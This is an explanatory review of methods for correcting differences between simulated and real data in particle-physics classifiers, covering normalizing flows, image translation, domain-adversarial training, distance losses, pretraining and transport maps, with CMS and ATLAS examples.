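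With many features, the determinant of an arbitrary function would take a lot of computation. In an *autoregressive* flow, the i-th output depends only on the first i features, so the matrix of derivatives is triangular and its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. The flow transforms feature i with a rising curve made of several smoothly joined pieces, and a neural network sets the curve's shape based on the earlier features. A flow with one such transformation would learn the same map as the chain in the two-feature example. Real flows stack several transformations, which makes them more flexible.

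Daumann, Donega and colleagues (2024), in *One flow to correct them all*, simplified the use of flows for correcting simulation by training a single flow on both simulation and data. Earlier proposals trained two or three flows together, or one for each feature. The single flow has the switch between simulation and data that CMS later adopted. It also uses quantities such as momentum without correcting them. As in the CMS study of electron showers, reweighting first removes any differences in these quantities between the two samples.

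They tested the method on artificial data with seven variables. Three imitated a particle's momentum, its direction and the noise in the detector. The other four were the features to correct. Two of these were roughly normal, and two had a spike at zero followed by a tail, as isolation does. The "simulation" differed from the "data" in the shapes of the features, their correlations and their dependence on the other three variables. They used 60% of the 2.5 million events in each sample for training.

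Flows work poorly on distributions with spikes, because f has to be smooth. Daumann and colleagues therefore replaced each zero with a random value from a narrow triangular distribution that doesn't overlap with the tail. After the correction, any value in that range is set back to zero. This lets events move between the spike and the tail, as in CMS's earlier method, but the flow learns these moves along with the rest of the correction.

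After correction, each feature agreed with the data to 1–2% in the bulk of its distribution and to a few percent in the tails. Correlations agreed to about 0.01. A discriminator reached an AUC of 0.88 on the uncorrected simulation, but only 0.52 when retrained from scratch on the corrected one. A shift of 0.07 standard deviations in one normally distributed feature would also give 0.52. Some of the remaining difference came from how the samples were prepared, since the AUC fell when the authors improved the reweighting of the three other variables. A network with twice as many transformations did no better.

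These results show that the method can correct complicated correlations, but the test was favourable because it had only four features, plenty of events and no contamination from other kinds of event.

### The CMS measurement at 13.6 TeV

CMS used such a flow in its first measurement of Higgs bosons decaying to two photons at the LHC's higher collision energy, *Measurements of inclusive and differential Higgs boson production cross sections* (CMS Collaboration, 2025). The flow corrected all the photon classifier's shower-shape and isolation features, as well as the estimated precision of each photon's energy measurement. CMS uses this estimate to sort events into three categories, because well-measured photons give a narrower Higgs peak.

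The flow must be trained on a control region, but pure samples of photons are rare, so CMS used electrons from Z decays, whose showers closely resemble those of photons. CMS selected events in which one electron passed strict requirements and used the other, which did not have to pass them, as an unbiased example. After the correction, the classifier's scores differed between simulation and data by an average of 1.7% per histogram bin in the central part of the calorimeter and 2.0% at the ends.

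CMS derived the correction from electrons, so it also checked the correction on real photons from Z bosons that decay into two muons and a photon. Simulation and data agreed within the uncertainties for both the classifier's score and the energy-precision estimate. CMS then measured scale factors for any remaining mismatch, which were compatible with 1.

After correction with the flow, the photon classifier contributed only 1.0% to the uncertainty of the measured Higgs production rate. The estimate of energy precision was harder to correct. CMS assigned it an uncertainty of 5%, which can move events between categories and changes the measured rate by about 4%. This was the largest systematic uncertainty in the measurement, but neither source limited the result because the statistical uncertainty was 15%.

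It isn't clear that the flow was more accurate than the chain it replaced. The classifier's contribution to the uncertainty was 1.5% with the chain and 1.0% with the flow, but the two measurements used different data and the detector had changed. The flow's practical advantage is clearer, since the one in CMS's later study of electron showers trained in about an hour on one graphics card and worked well with little adjustment of its settings.

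That later study also shows how real data differ from an artificial test. In the central part of the detector, the flow reduced the distance between the simulated and real distributions of one of the worst-simulated features, the ratio of energy in the hadron calorimeter to energy in the electromagnetic one, by a factor of about 100. But it reduced the total mismatch in correlations, calculated without the two hadron-calorimeter features, by a factor of only 2.2. The classifier's scores on the corrected simulation still differed from its scores on real data by more than statistical fluctuations can explain. CMS measured this difference with the chi-squared per degree of freedom, which should be close to 1 for samples from the same distribution. In the central part, it fell from 284 to 13. With millions of events, even a difference of a percent or so is easy to detect.

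### Does it matter where each event goes?

Algren and colleagues object that a flow doesn't generally find the map that moves events the least, because flows are trained to maximize a likelihood. The likelihood depends on how well the flow models the densities in simulation and data, but not on how far each event moves.

In the two-feature example, the chain, or a flow with one autoregressive transformation, changes only x₂, and its average squared movement is 0.16. Putting x₂ first gives a different map that achieves closure just as well. The optimal transport map treats the features equally. It multiplies their difference by 1.58 and their sum by 0.91, and its average squared movement is 0.08, half that of the chain.

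Golling, Klein and colleagues found a more extreme case in *Flows for Flows* (2023). They drew two samples from the same distribution, four overlapping circles, so the best correction was to do nothing. They trained one flow for each sample and moved events from the first sample to the second through the shared noise distribution. The moved sample had the right shape, but many points had ended up in a different circle. In tests with other shapes, adding a penalty for movement to the loss greatly shortened the moves, while starting training from a map that leaves events in place gave a longer average move than the two separate flows.

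A single flow with a switch may be less prone to this. When two samples are identical, the switch can have no effect, so that every event returns to where it started, but maximizing the likelihood doesn't guarantee this. Daumann and colleagues argue that flows preserve quantiles because each transformation uses increasing functions. This is strictly true for one feature, but with several, each function depends on the other features, so events can change their order in any one of them.

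The main argument for flows is that they work in practice. The distribution of a classifier's scores depends only on the joint distribution of its inputs, so if a flow reproduces that joint distribution correctly, how it moves individual simulated events doesn't affect the score distribution. CMS also found that most events stayed close to their original values for three of the four features it examined. The exception was the hadron-calorimeter ratio, which was badly wrong before the correction.

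This defence is strongest for a sample with a single class, such as CMS's electron sample, in which background made up only about 0.1% of the events. It is weaker if an analysis combines the corrected features with others that the flow never received, because a flow that shuffles events can destroy the relation between the two sets. And if a sample contains several classes and the flow isn't given the class labels, shuffling can move an event into a region that belongs to another class while the event keeps its old label. In the example with the circles, this would happen if each circle were a class. Golling and colleagues argue that a map doesn't have to minimise movement to be useful, but that one that favours small movements may be more robust.

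### Translating whole images

In computer vision, the input is an image or a video, so a correction has to change many pixel values at once. Researchers train a translator network to turn a simulated image into a realistic one. The translated image keeps the original's label, so a classifier can train on it as if it were a labelled photograph.

Later systems followed the approach of two early ones. SimGAN (2017) made computer-generated pictures of eyes more realistic, to train a network that estimates where a person is looking. Its translator was trained to produce pictures that a discriminator could not tell from real ones, and a penalty on the change in each picture helped preserve the direction of the gaze. CyCADA (2018) translated street scenes from a video game into realistic ones. It added a second translator for the opposite direction and penalized differences between an original image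 and the result of translating it there and back. It also penalized translations that changed the predictions of a classifier trained on simulation.

Newer translators are large generative video models. Researchers give the model maps of a simulated scene's edges, depth or objects, and it generates a realistic video that follows them. *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) applies this to simulated videos of robots, changing the lighting, colours and textures while aiming to keep the robot's movements. Combining several maps preserved the robot's shape better than using a single map and produced fewer broken-looking objects. Such models generate long videos in chunks, each building on the last, so errors can accumulate. The successor to Cosmos-Transfer1, described in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), accumulates fewer errors.

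*RoboTransfer* (2025) addresses videos from several cameras. In its comparison, Cosmos-Transfer worked well for a fixed central camera but much less well for moving side views. RoboTransfer kept the views more consistent with one another. This consistency matters for a robot that learns to grasp from several cameras, because an object's position has to match across them.

These comparisons measure video quality, but a more realistic video doesn't necessarily train a better model. A direct test would train one model on the raw simulation and another on the translated version, then compare both on real data. The robot experiment in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* instead uses the translator to vary the appearance of demonstrations that people recorded on a real robot. It therefore tests whether a robot can handle unfamiliar scenery, not whether translation can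 correct simulated data.

The main danger of translation is that it can change what the label describes. A discriminator compares two collections of images and doesn't check whether each image still matches its label. Suppose half of the simulated images show a certain object but only 10% of the real ones do. For the translated collection to match the real one, at least 80% of the simulated images with the object have to lose it, even though they are still labeled as containing it. Similarly, if real streets have more trees than simulated ones, the translator may add trees to an area labeled as sky.

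The safeguards in these systems reduce this risk without removing it. A round trip doesn't protect labels on its own, because one translator could turn every 3 into an 8 and every 8 into a 3, and the other could reverse the swap. Comparing a classifier's predictions before and after translation would detect this, but that classifier was trained on the simulation and may be wrong about realistic images. Maps of edges and objects protect only what they record. A map that marks the outline of a cup keeps the cup in place, which is enough for training a robot to pick it up but not for training a classifier to find cracked cups, because the translator could add or remove a crack without changing the outline.

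## How can a network be trained to ignore the difference between simulation and data?

The corrections described so far change the simulated examples. Researchers can instead train the classifier to rely less on whatever the simulator gets wrong, without first having to identify the faulty features.

The network can be trained on labelled simulation and unlabelled data together. It uses the simulation to learn to tell the classes apart. An extra term in the loss penalises differences between the distributions of the network's representations of simulated and real examples. Methods vary mainly in how they measure these differences.

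### Gradient reversal

The best-known method, *domain-adversarial training*, uses an adversary to measure the difference. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the underlying technique, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015) added a theoretical justification and tested it on more tasks.

The network has three parts: the shared layers, which compute the representation z; the head; and the adversary, a discriminator that receives z instead of the original features. Training uses two cross-entropy losses. The classification loss L_class uses only source examples because it requires class labels. The adversary's loss L_adv uses all examples because researchers always know which sample an example came from.

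At each step, the head changes to reduce L_class and the adversary changes to reduce L_adv. The shared layers change to reduce L_class but *increase* L_adv. For a weight w in the shared layers, the gradient is

G = ∂L_class/∂w − λ ∂L_adv/∂w,

where λ sets the strength of the adaptation. Suppose that increasing w makes the classes easier to separate, so that ∂L_class/∂w = −0.02, but also makes the source easier to distinguish from the target, so that ∂L_adv/∂w = −0.05. With λ = 0.2, G is −0.01 and training increases the weight. With λ = 1, G is +0.03 and training reduces it. The shared layers therefore give up a useful feature if it reveals too much about where an example came from.

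Standard training software can do all this with one extra component, the *gradient reversal layer*, which sits between the shared layers and the adversary. It passes z forward unchanged and multiplies the gradients of the adversary's loss by −λ as they travel back to the shared layers.

Early in training, the adversary has learned little and its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore increase λ gradually in their image experiments, according to

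λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the fraction of training completed. The strength starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. This schedule applies only to the shared layers. The adversary itself learns at full speed from the beginning.

The justification comes from a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which limits a classifier's error rate on the target:

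target error ≤ source error + d + β + terms that shrink as the samples grow.

Here d measures how well a discriminator can separate source from target. In practice, researchers estimate it as d = 2(1 − 2e), where e is the discriminator's error rate on examples it didn't train on. A discriminator that guesses at random gives d = 0, and a perfect one gives d = 2. β is at least the smallest combined error that a single classifier could have on both samples. Training reduces the source error through L_class and reduces d through the adversary.

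The theorem motivates the method but guarantees little. A discriminator that is wrong 25% of the time already gives d = 1, and the bound then allows any target error. Nobody can measure β without target labels, and matching the representations can increase β, for example when the class proportions differ.

The lack of target labels also makes λ hard to choose. In their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues used *reverse validation*. For each value of λ, they trained a classifier and used it to label the target examples. They then swapped the roles of source and target, trained a second classifier on those labels, and tested it on source examples with known labels. If the first classifier had labelled the target badly, the second should do badly too, so they kept the λ that gave the second classifier the lowest error.

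The method worked well for networks trained on synthetic images. A network that learned to read digits from 500,000 computer-generated images recognised 86.7% of digits in photographs of house numbers. Adaptation raised this to 91.1%, close to the 92.2% of a network trained on labelled photographs. For traffic signs, adaptation raised accuracy from 79.0% to 88.7%, but training on labelled photographs gave 99.8%.

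The method failed when the network was trained on simple handwritten digits and applied to house numbers, with accuracy staying at about 25%. In the opposite direction, adaptation raised accuracy from 54.9% to 73.9%. Ganin and colleagues suggest that this is because, before adaptation, the network trained on house numbers already gave the two kinds of image overlapping representations, while the one trained on handwritten digits kept them well apart.

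### Calculating a distance instead

Other methods replace the adversary with a formula for the distance between the two sets of representations. The total loss is then L_class + λ L_dist, and training adjusts the whole network to reduce it. This avoids training two networks against each other, but the formula determines which differences the loss penalizes.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares how similar examples are within each sample and between samples. If z and z′ are representations of simulated examples, and z\* and z\*′ of real ones, then

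MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(z\*, z\*′)] − 2E[k(z, z\*)],

where the *kernel* k measures the similarity of two vectors. With the simplest kernel, k(z, z\*) = z·z\*, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two means. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − z\*‖²/2b²), responds to any difference in the distributions, but the result depends on the width b. If b is much too small, almost every pair counts as completely different. If it is much too large, almost every pair counts as identical. Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *SIDDA*, add that MMD can be biased in small samples and often struggles when the representation has many dimensions.

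*Correlation alignment* (CORAL) compares the covariance matrices of simulation and data, with a loss proportional to the sum of the squared differences between their entries. CORAL and the simplest MMD miss different errors. If both classes shift by 0.3, as in the one-feature example, the means differ by 0.3 but the variance stays the same, so CORAL gives zero. In the earlier two-feature example, where only the correlation is wrong, the simplest MMD gives zero and the sum in CORAL is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.18.

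The *Sinkhorn divergence* uses the cost of optimal transport. A transport plan γ specifies how much of the weight of simulated example i goes to real example j. The method finds the plan that minimises

OT_ε = Σ γ_ij ‖z_i − z\*_j‖² − ε H(γ),

where H(γ) = −Σ γ_ij ln γ_ij is the plan's entropy. (Pandya and colleagues print the entropy term with the opposite sign, which would favour concentrated plans over spread-out ones.) The entropy term makes the calculation much faster, but it also means that moving a distribution onto itself has a non-zero cost. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts this:

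S_ε = OT_ε(sim, data) − ½ OT_ε(sim, sim) − ½ OT_ε(data, data).

When ε is close to zero, S_ε is the ordinary transport cost. When ε is very large, the plan spreads every simulated example evenly over all the real ones, and S_ε becomes a form of MMD that, with squared distances, compares only the means. Here the plan only provides a cost for training to reduce, whereas the transport maps described earlier correct events.

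SIDDA also sets the strength of the adaptation automatically. Its loss is

L = L_class/(2η₁²) + L_dist/(2η₂²) + ln|η₁η₂|,

and training adjusts η₁ and η₂ along with the network's weights. For a fixed value of either loss, the best η² equals that loss, so each term gets a weight inversely proportional to its size. Without a limit, the alignment term could come to dominate as it shrinks. Pandya and colleagues therefore keep η₂/η₁ at 0.25 or more, which means that the alignment loss never gets more than 16 times the weight of the classification loss. They also reset ε during training, to 5% of the largest distance between a simulated and a real representation.

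Ganin and colleagues compared adversarial training with two earlier distance-based methods on photographs of office objects. In the hardest test, the network learned from product pictures on Amazon and had to recognise objects in webcam images. Its accuracy was 64.2% without adaptation and 73.0% with adversarial training. The distance-based method that matches means reached 61.8%, and the one that uses several kernels reached 68.5%. In two easier tests, all four results were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. The comparison favours adversarial training, but it is from 2015 and doesn't include the Sinkhorn divergence.

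### Robustness can cost accuracy

Training a network to ignore a badly simulated feature can discard useful information, just as removing the feature can. Suppose a classifier uses two independent features, each of which follows N(0,1) for background and N(2,1) for signal in the simulation. The simulation describes the first feature correctly, but real values of the second are 0.3 lower for both classes. One network adds the two features, which is the best choice in simulation, and another uses only the first. Both networks set their threshold halfway between the simulated class means.

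| | Signal kept in simulation | Signal kept in data | Background kept in simulation | Background kept in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 92.1% | 88.5% | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| First feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The first network is better on real data because it keeps more signal and less background, even though the simulation predicts the second network's performance perfectly. If physicists can measure scale factors accurately, they should prefer the first network. Adaptation is more useful when they can't, or when an analysis uses the whole distribution of scores and not just the efficiency of one cut.

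Adaptation doesn't always make the network worse at separating the classes. If real values were 0.3 higher than simulated ones in the first feature and 0.3 lower in the second, the differences would cancel in the sum of the two features. The sum is also the best combination for separating the classes, so the network could use it to match simulation to data without separating them any less well.

Sheldon, Rankin and Harris (2025), in *MACK*, measured the trade-off for a tagger that looks for jets from a hypothetical new particle. Two settings of Pythia stood in for simulation and data. They paired jets from one sample with jets from the other that had a similar arrangement of energy, and trained a network to give both jets in a pair the same representation. Additional loss terms stopped the network from giving every jet the same representation. They then trained a classifier on the representations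 of the labelled jets.

At a cut that keeps 30% of the signal, the background efficiency of an ordinary tagger differed by 25% between the samples. Paired training reduced the difference to 8.5%. But the new tagger accepted 0.84% of the simulated background, compared with 0.53% for the ordinary tagger. The ordinary tagger also had a higher AUC on both samples, including the one that stood in for data (0.906 against 0.891).

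Five epochs of further training on labelled simulation recovered almost all of the lost performance, and the difference in background efficiency stayed at about 8%. The benefit was less clear at a looser cut that keeps half of the signal. There, the difference was 15% for the ordinary tagger and 12% after the further training, with uncertainties of about 3 percentage points. Longer training on simulation removed the benefit at this cut.

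### The displaced-jet tagger

*A deep neural network to search for new long-lived particles decaying to jets* (CMS Collaboration, 2019) describes the collaboration's first use of gradient reversal with real collisions. Some theories predict new particles that travel millimetres or metres before decaying into jets. The tagger uses about 600 input features to identify these displaced jets.

CMS trained the adversary on jets from a control region with one muon. It weighted the simulated processes by their expected rates, so that the adversary couldn't distinguish simulation from data by a difference in the mix of jets alone. The strength λ rose on a schedule with the same shape as Ganin's, but towards 30 instead of 1.

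Without adaptation, the number of jets at a given score differed by up to 50% between simulation and data. Adaptation reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, by a factor of about ten. Agreement also improved in a two-muon sample that CMS had not used for training.

These samples contain only background. Nobody has observed a long-lived particle of this kind, so there is no control region for signal jets. Good agreement between simulation and data for background doesn't show that the simulated signal efficiency is right. CMS proposed fitting a signal scale factor as part of the search. For particles that travel about a metre, the tagger performed better in simulation without adaptation. CMS attributes this to patterns that exist only in the simulation. That explanation is plausible but can't be checked without real signal.

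### DeepTau v2.5

CMS later applied gradient reversal to particles that it can select in real data. The tau lepton is a heavy relative of the electron, and about 65% of taus decay into hadrons and a neutrino. The result resembles a narrow jet with few particles. DeepTau is the CMS network that distinguishes such taus from ordinary jets, electrons and muons. Its score against jets is

D_jet = y_τ / (y_τ + y_jet),

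where y_τ and y_jet are the network's estimated probabilities for a tau and a jet.

Version 2.1 was trained only on simulation. Its disagreement with data grew towards high scores, according to *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation* (CMS Collaboration, 2025). The sample is purest at high scores, so this region matters most for physics analyses. Scale factors could correct the efficiency of a chosen cut, but they added uncertainty and didn't correct the shape of the score distribution, so analyses couldn't rely on the raw score as an input.

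CMS removed a few badly simulated inputs, the coordinates of a point on the tau's main track. It kept other imperfectly simulated inputs because they were important for classification. Its studies also showed that the errors involved many variables at once, so the affected inputs were very difficult to find and correct with traditional methods.

To train the adversary, CMS needed a control region with many real taus. It selected events in which a Z boson decays into two taus, one of which decays into a muon and the other into hadrons. The muon identifies the event, and the hadronic tau serves as the training example. CMS estimates from simulation that 76% of the selected candidates are real taus. The simulated sample also includes the main backgrounds, so the adversary compares a mixture of real taus and background in simulation with a similar mixture in data. To reach this purity, CMS also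 required a v2.1 score above 0.9, so the adversary trains only on candidates to which the old version gave high scores.

Training had two stages. CMS first trained the shared layers and the head on about 100 million simulated candidates, without an adversary. It then added the adversary and continued training with both losses, calculating L_class on the original simulated sample and L_adv on the control region. In this stage, the gradient for the shared layers was

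G = k₁ ∂L_class/∂w − k₂ ∂L_adv/∂w, with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 10.

Apart from the overall scale, this is the same formula as before with λ = k₂/k₁ = 10. The contributions of adaptation and classification also depend on the sizes of their gradients, so this ratio doesn't mean that adaptation contributed ten times as much. CMS chose k₁ and k₂ by comparing the adversary's output distributions for simulation and data while monitoring classification performance. The adversary's output is a weak test of agreement on its own, since the shared layers are trained specifically to defeat that adversary.

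The clearest improvement was in the highest bin of D_jet, where the difference between simulation and data fell from 17.4% to 0.9%. More than 96% of the candidates in that bin are real taus. In most other bins, simulation and data agreed within statistical uncertainties. However, CMS measured this in the same 2018 control region it had used for the adaptation, so the result mainly shows that the training worked as intended.

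The 2022 data were a harder test because the collision energy had risen from 13 to 13.6 TeV, each crossing of the proton beams produced an average of 46 collisions instead of 37, and the detector had changed. Adaptation still improved the agreement in the highest bins, but clear differences remained. CMS expects that retraining with the new data would make the agreement about as good as in 2018.

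Physicists still need scale factors with v2.5. These are closer to 1 than with v2.1 in both periods, but measured and simulated efficiencies differ by up to about 10% in 2018 and 15% in 2022. This is compatible with the 0.9% in the last bin, because that figure compares candidates that have already passed the control region's selection. A scale factor also covers errors in reconstructing the tau, such as wrongly simulated track hits, and adaptation cannot recover candidates that never reach the network.

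The benefit was also limited to the kind of taus in the control region. The adaptation didn't specifically target taus with a transverse momentum above 100 GeV. CMS checked these with decays of W bosons, and the scale factors agreed with 1 equally well for both versions, within uncertainties of 8% to 16%. For muons mistaken for taus, the scale factors of v2.5 are still far from 1 towards the ends of the detector.

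At the same tau efficiency, v2.5 also accepts 30–50% fewer ordinary jets than v2.1. CMS credits this to refined training, with a larger and better balanced sample, better settings and revised inputs, so it isn't evidence that adaptation makes a classifier more accurate. At high momentum and tight cuts, however, v2.5 rejects electrons and muons slightly less well than v2.1. CMS thinks this is probably because adaptation suppressed combinations of features that help to identify these particles but differ between simulation and data.

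### Pretraining on real data

Another approach trains the network on real data first and then on simulation, without comparing the two. The first stage needs no labels. It is meant to teach the network a representation based on patterns that exist in nature, so that it has less to learn from the simulation.

Hao, Kansal and colleagues (2025) tested this idea for top-quark jets in *RINO*. Their method trains a network on views of the same jet at different levels of detail. An algorithm merges nearby particles step by step, roughly reversing the parton shower, and stops when between 1 and 64 clusters remain. Two copies of the network process these views. The *teacher* receives only coarse views, with up to four clusters. The *student* receives coarse and fine views, including the full jet, and learns to reproduce the teacher's output for all of them. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving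 average of the student's.

A representation that stays the same across these views should depend less on the finest details of a jet, where simulators are least reliable. After pretraining, Hao and colleagues added a head and trained it on labelled simulation. They kept the pretrained layers fixed for the first 40 epochs, then trained them at a much lower learning rate, because faster changes often led to overfitting.

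The test used two public collections of simulated jets, made with different software. JetClass stood in for data and JetNet for simulation. The network was pretrained on ordinary jets from JetClass, then trained to identify top jets using labelled examples from JetNet. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same network trained only on JetNet, with the same type of head.

| Network size (parameters) | JetClass, no pretraining | JetClass, RINO | JetNet, no pretraining | JetNet, RINO |
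|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 60.1% | 75.5% | 91.0% | 86.3% |
| 200,000 | 55.1% | 81.2% | 91.0% | 86.5% |
| 1 million | 59.5% | 76.9% | 91.0% | 86.2% |
| 5 million | 62.9% | 77.2% | 91.0% | 86.9% |

Pretraining raised the accuracy on the stand-in for data by 14 to 26 percentage points and lowered it on the stand-in for simulation by 4 to 5. It also made the results more consistent. Without pretraining, accuracy on JetClass varied by 4 to 6 points between repeated runs.

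The pretrained representation contained more information than the final classifier used. When Hao and colleagues trained decision trees directly on the representations of labelled JetClass jets, the accuracy was about 88%, even though pretraining included no top jets. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from learning the classes on JetNet, a step that still depends on simulation after pretraining.

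The gain may be smaller in real experiments. Without pretraining, accuracy fell from 91% to about 60% between the two collections, a much larger mismatch than CMS found for DeepTau. An established tagger has less to gain from pretraining if its simulation is already close to the data, but it might still lose a few points of accuracy. *Masked particle modelling*, an earlier method that fills in missing particles, was also tried with pretraining on real collisions. Hao and colleagues note that further training of its whole network on simulation didn't consistently do better than keeping the pretrained layers fixed.

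## How can the representation of an already trained classifier be corrected?

Adversarial training, distance losses and pretraining all produce a new classifier. Physicists who already have a trained one can leave its weights as they are and correct its representation instead. They learn a transport map on the vectors that one inner layer produces, then apply it to simulated examples only:

1. Train the classifier on labelled simulation and freeze its weights.
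2. Run simulated and real examples from a control region through the classifier as far as the chosen layer, and store the resulting vectors z.
3. Learn a map T that moves the simulated vectors so that they are distributed like the real ones.
4. For each simulated example in a later analysis, calculate z, replace it with T(z) and pass the result through the unchanged head.
5. Run real examples through the whole classifier as before, without the map.

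The scores of real examples therefore stay the same, and only the simulation's predictions change. In the one-feature example, with the feature as z, the map subtracts 0.3 from every simulated value. This lowers the predicted signal efficiency from 84.1% to the true 75.8% and the predicted background efficiency from 15.9% to the true 9.7%, which makes the signal count correct. The map doesn't improve the classifier's performance, because the classifier still accepts values above 1, while the best cut for the real data would be 0.7, halfway between the real means.

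### One correction for many uses

The main advantage over retraining is that one map can serve many later uses. If the moved simulated vectors T(z) have the same distribution as the real vectors z, then for any function h, h(T(z)) in simulation has the same distribution as h(z) in data. The function could be the existing head, a ratio of two of its scores, or a new network trained on z years later.

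This saves a lot of work, because scale factors need a separate measurement for every combination of class pair and cut. A tagger with ten classes can separate 45 pairs, and each analysis may choose its own cut. Algren and colleagues also have in mind foundation models, large general-purpose networks whose representations serve as inputs for many other tasks. They write that particle physics has lacked a method for correcting such representations.

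The guarantee holds exactly only if the map is exact. Suppose a simulated vector is still wrong by 0.05 in one direction after the correction. A head that multiplies the component in this direction by 10 turns the error into 0.5, while a head that ignores the direction removes the error. Good agreement between one head's scores on simulated and real data therefore doesn't prove that the scores of a new head for another task would agree equally well.

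A map on an early layer covers more uses than a map on the final scores, but it usually has to match more numbers. A map on the final scores is easier to learn but covers only what physicists can calculate from those scores. The ATLAS Collaboration used real collisions to correct the final scores. Its correction adjusts the classifier's probabilities for three jet types, and it applies only to bottom jets.

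### The test in *Mind the Gap*

Algren and colleagues used simulated jets from JetClass, the public collection also used in the RINO test, to test a map on an inner layer. Their classifier distinguishes ten classes: five decays of the Higgs boson, two of the top quark, the decays of W and Z bosons into quarks, and ordinary jets from light quarks and gluons. A transformer summarises the particles in a jet as 512 numbers. The head reduces these to 128, passes them through several more layers of the same width and returns ten scores. The map acts on the first of the 128-number layers, so most of the head comes after it.

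A second simulation stood in for real data. It differed from the first in two ways:

- *Impact parameters.* The impact parameter of a track is the distance by which it misses the collision point. Algren and colleagues smeared it by an additional 10–30%, based on an ATLAS calibration study, to imitate errors in the simulated detector.
- *Theory scales.* Calculations of the strong force depend on two arbitrary energy scales, because physicists have to cut the series of terms off. Algren and colleagues raised both settings from 1 to 2. As Cruz-Martinez and colleagues explain, physicists conventionally vary these scales to estimate the effect of the missing terms.

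The map used the pair of convex networks described earlier, trained on 8,181,000 ordinary jets from each simulation and validated on another 909,000 from each. The networks are simple enough to train on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory, but training them against each other is slow and took 48 hours.

Algren and colleagues first compared the *principal components* of the representation, the directions in which it varies most. Before the correction, the first five components differed visibly between the two simulations. The map greatly reduced these differences, both in single components and in pairs.

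This is a fairly weak test, because it can miss an error in a direction with little variance. For example, if two numbers have unit variance and a correlation of 0.99, their sum is the first principal component and contains 99.5% of the total variance. If the first number is 0.1 too high and the second 0.1 too low, the sum doesn't change, but the difference is off by 1.4 standard deviations, enough for a discriminator to reach an AUC of 0.84. Algren and colleagues also trained discriminators, which still detected differences in the corrected layer but almost none in the last layers of the head.

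Comparing physics discriminants, which are single numbers that combine several of the ten class probabilities, is more relevant to actual analyses. For example, one discriminant treats Higgs decays to bottom quarks as signal and top jets and ordinary jets as background. Others do the same for Higgs decays to charm quarks, or separate top jets from ordinary ones. The discriminants from the uncorrected simulation clearly disagreed with those from the stand-in for data. After the correction, the two agreed much better, although the map was not trained on the discriminants.

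However, all the jets in this comparison were ordinary jets, even those with high Higgs scores, so the result concerns how often an ordinary jet looks like a Higgs jet. A search for Higgs bosons also requires an estimate of how many Higgs jets pass the cut, which the experiment didn't test.

### What real data would add

Both samples came from the same event generator and simplified detector simulation, and neither included the additional collisions that accompany most real ones. Algren and colleagues also knew exactly which settings they had changed. Real data could differ from simulation in more ways, including errors in the hadronization model that nobody has identified.

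A real control region can also contain jets that the simulation lacks. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that a correction in many dimensions can hide signs of new physics. Suppose 1% of the jets in a control region come from an unknown particle. A sufficiently flexible map would reproduce the real distribution by moving about 1% of the simulated ordinary jets to where the unusual ones are. The corrected simulation would predict the excess, so nobody would notice it. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues therefore recommend checking every correction on control data.

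Algren and colleagues acknowledge that the map also ignores the jet's momentum. They compare the ideal case to a set of scales, which anyone can calibrate with known weights and then use for any object, because the reading depends only on weight. A tagger's response depends on more than the type of jet, so a correction for each type is enough only if the other influences are the same in the control region and the analysis, or if the simulation describes their effects correctly.

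Their jets had transverse momenta between 500 and 1000 GeV. In the one-feature example, suppose the real values are lower than the simulated ones by 0.2 for the low-momentum half of the jets and by 0.4 for the high-momentum half. A single map can only subtract about 0.3 from every simulated value. The predicted signal efficiency is then 75.8%, while the true values are 78.8% at low momentum and 72.6% at high momentum. These errors nearly cancel in an analysis that uses all the jets, but if it selects only high-momentum jets, the predicted efficiency is 4% too high.

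This limitation seems easier to remove than the others, since ATLAS has already derived momentum-dependent maps for tagger scores. But a similar map for 128 numbers would probably need more data, because a different correction would have to be fitted at each momentum from the same control sample.

### Can a map for one class correct another?

Ordinary jets are by far the easiest to collect, but a map learned only on them generally doesn't work for other classes, even if the simulation makes the same mistake for all jets.

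Suppose the random error in a tracking detector's displacement measurements has a standard deviation of 1 in simulation and 1.2 in real data. For a jet from a light quark, the true displacement is close to zero, so almost all of the measured displacement is error, and the correct map from simulation to data multiplies displacements by 1.2. In a bottom jet, most of the displacement is real. If the true displacements follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, the total width is √(25 + 1) = 5.10 in simulation and √(25 + 1.44) = 5.14 in data, so the correct map multiplies displacements by only 1.008. Applying the light-quark map to bottom jets would make their displacements almost 20% too large.

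The corrections for signal and background can even point in opposite directions. Kim and Yang (2026), in *Data-Driven, Geometry-Aware Optimal-Transport Calibration of Flavor Taggers*, note that simulations often overestimate how many bottom jets get high bottom scores but underestimate how many light jets do. In the one-feature example, this would mean that real signal values are 0.3 lower than simulated ones and real background values are 0.3 higher. Applying the background map, which adds 0.3, to the signal would raise the predicted efficiency from 84.1% to 90.3%, further from the true value of 75.8%.

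A representation with 128 numbers poses another problem. A classifier is trained to separate classes, so most top jets lie where there are few ordinary jets. A map learned on ordinary jets still returns an output there, because a neural network accepts any input, but hardly any training examples constrained that output.

Kim and Yang therefore learn separate maps for bottom, charm and light jets. Their maps act on the tagger's class probabilities, but the same reasons apply to maps that act on an inner layer. They also advise against training one network on all the jets with the class as an extra input. The combined training objective could lead the network to correct an error in one class by moving jets of another, or to concentrate on the most common class.

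Separate maps, like conventional scale factors, still rely on an assumption that Kim and Yang call transferability: once the jet's momentum and similar quantities are fixed, jets of a given type must look the same to the tagger in the control region and in the analysis. In Kim and Yang's test, the maps improved agreement in a mixture of jets not used in training. But all the mixtures came from the same simulated population, so the assumption was true by construction. They point out that the test therefore doesn't show whether the maps transfer to different kinds of collision.

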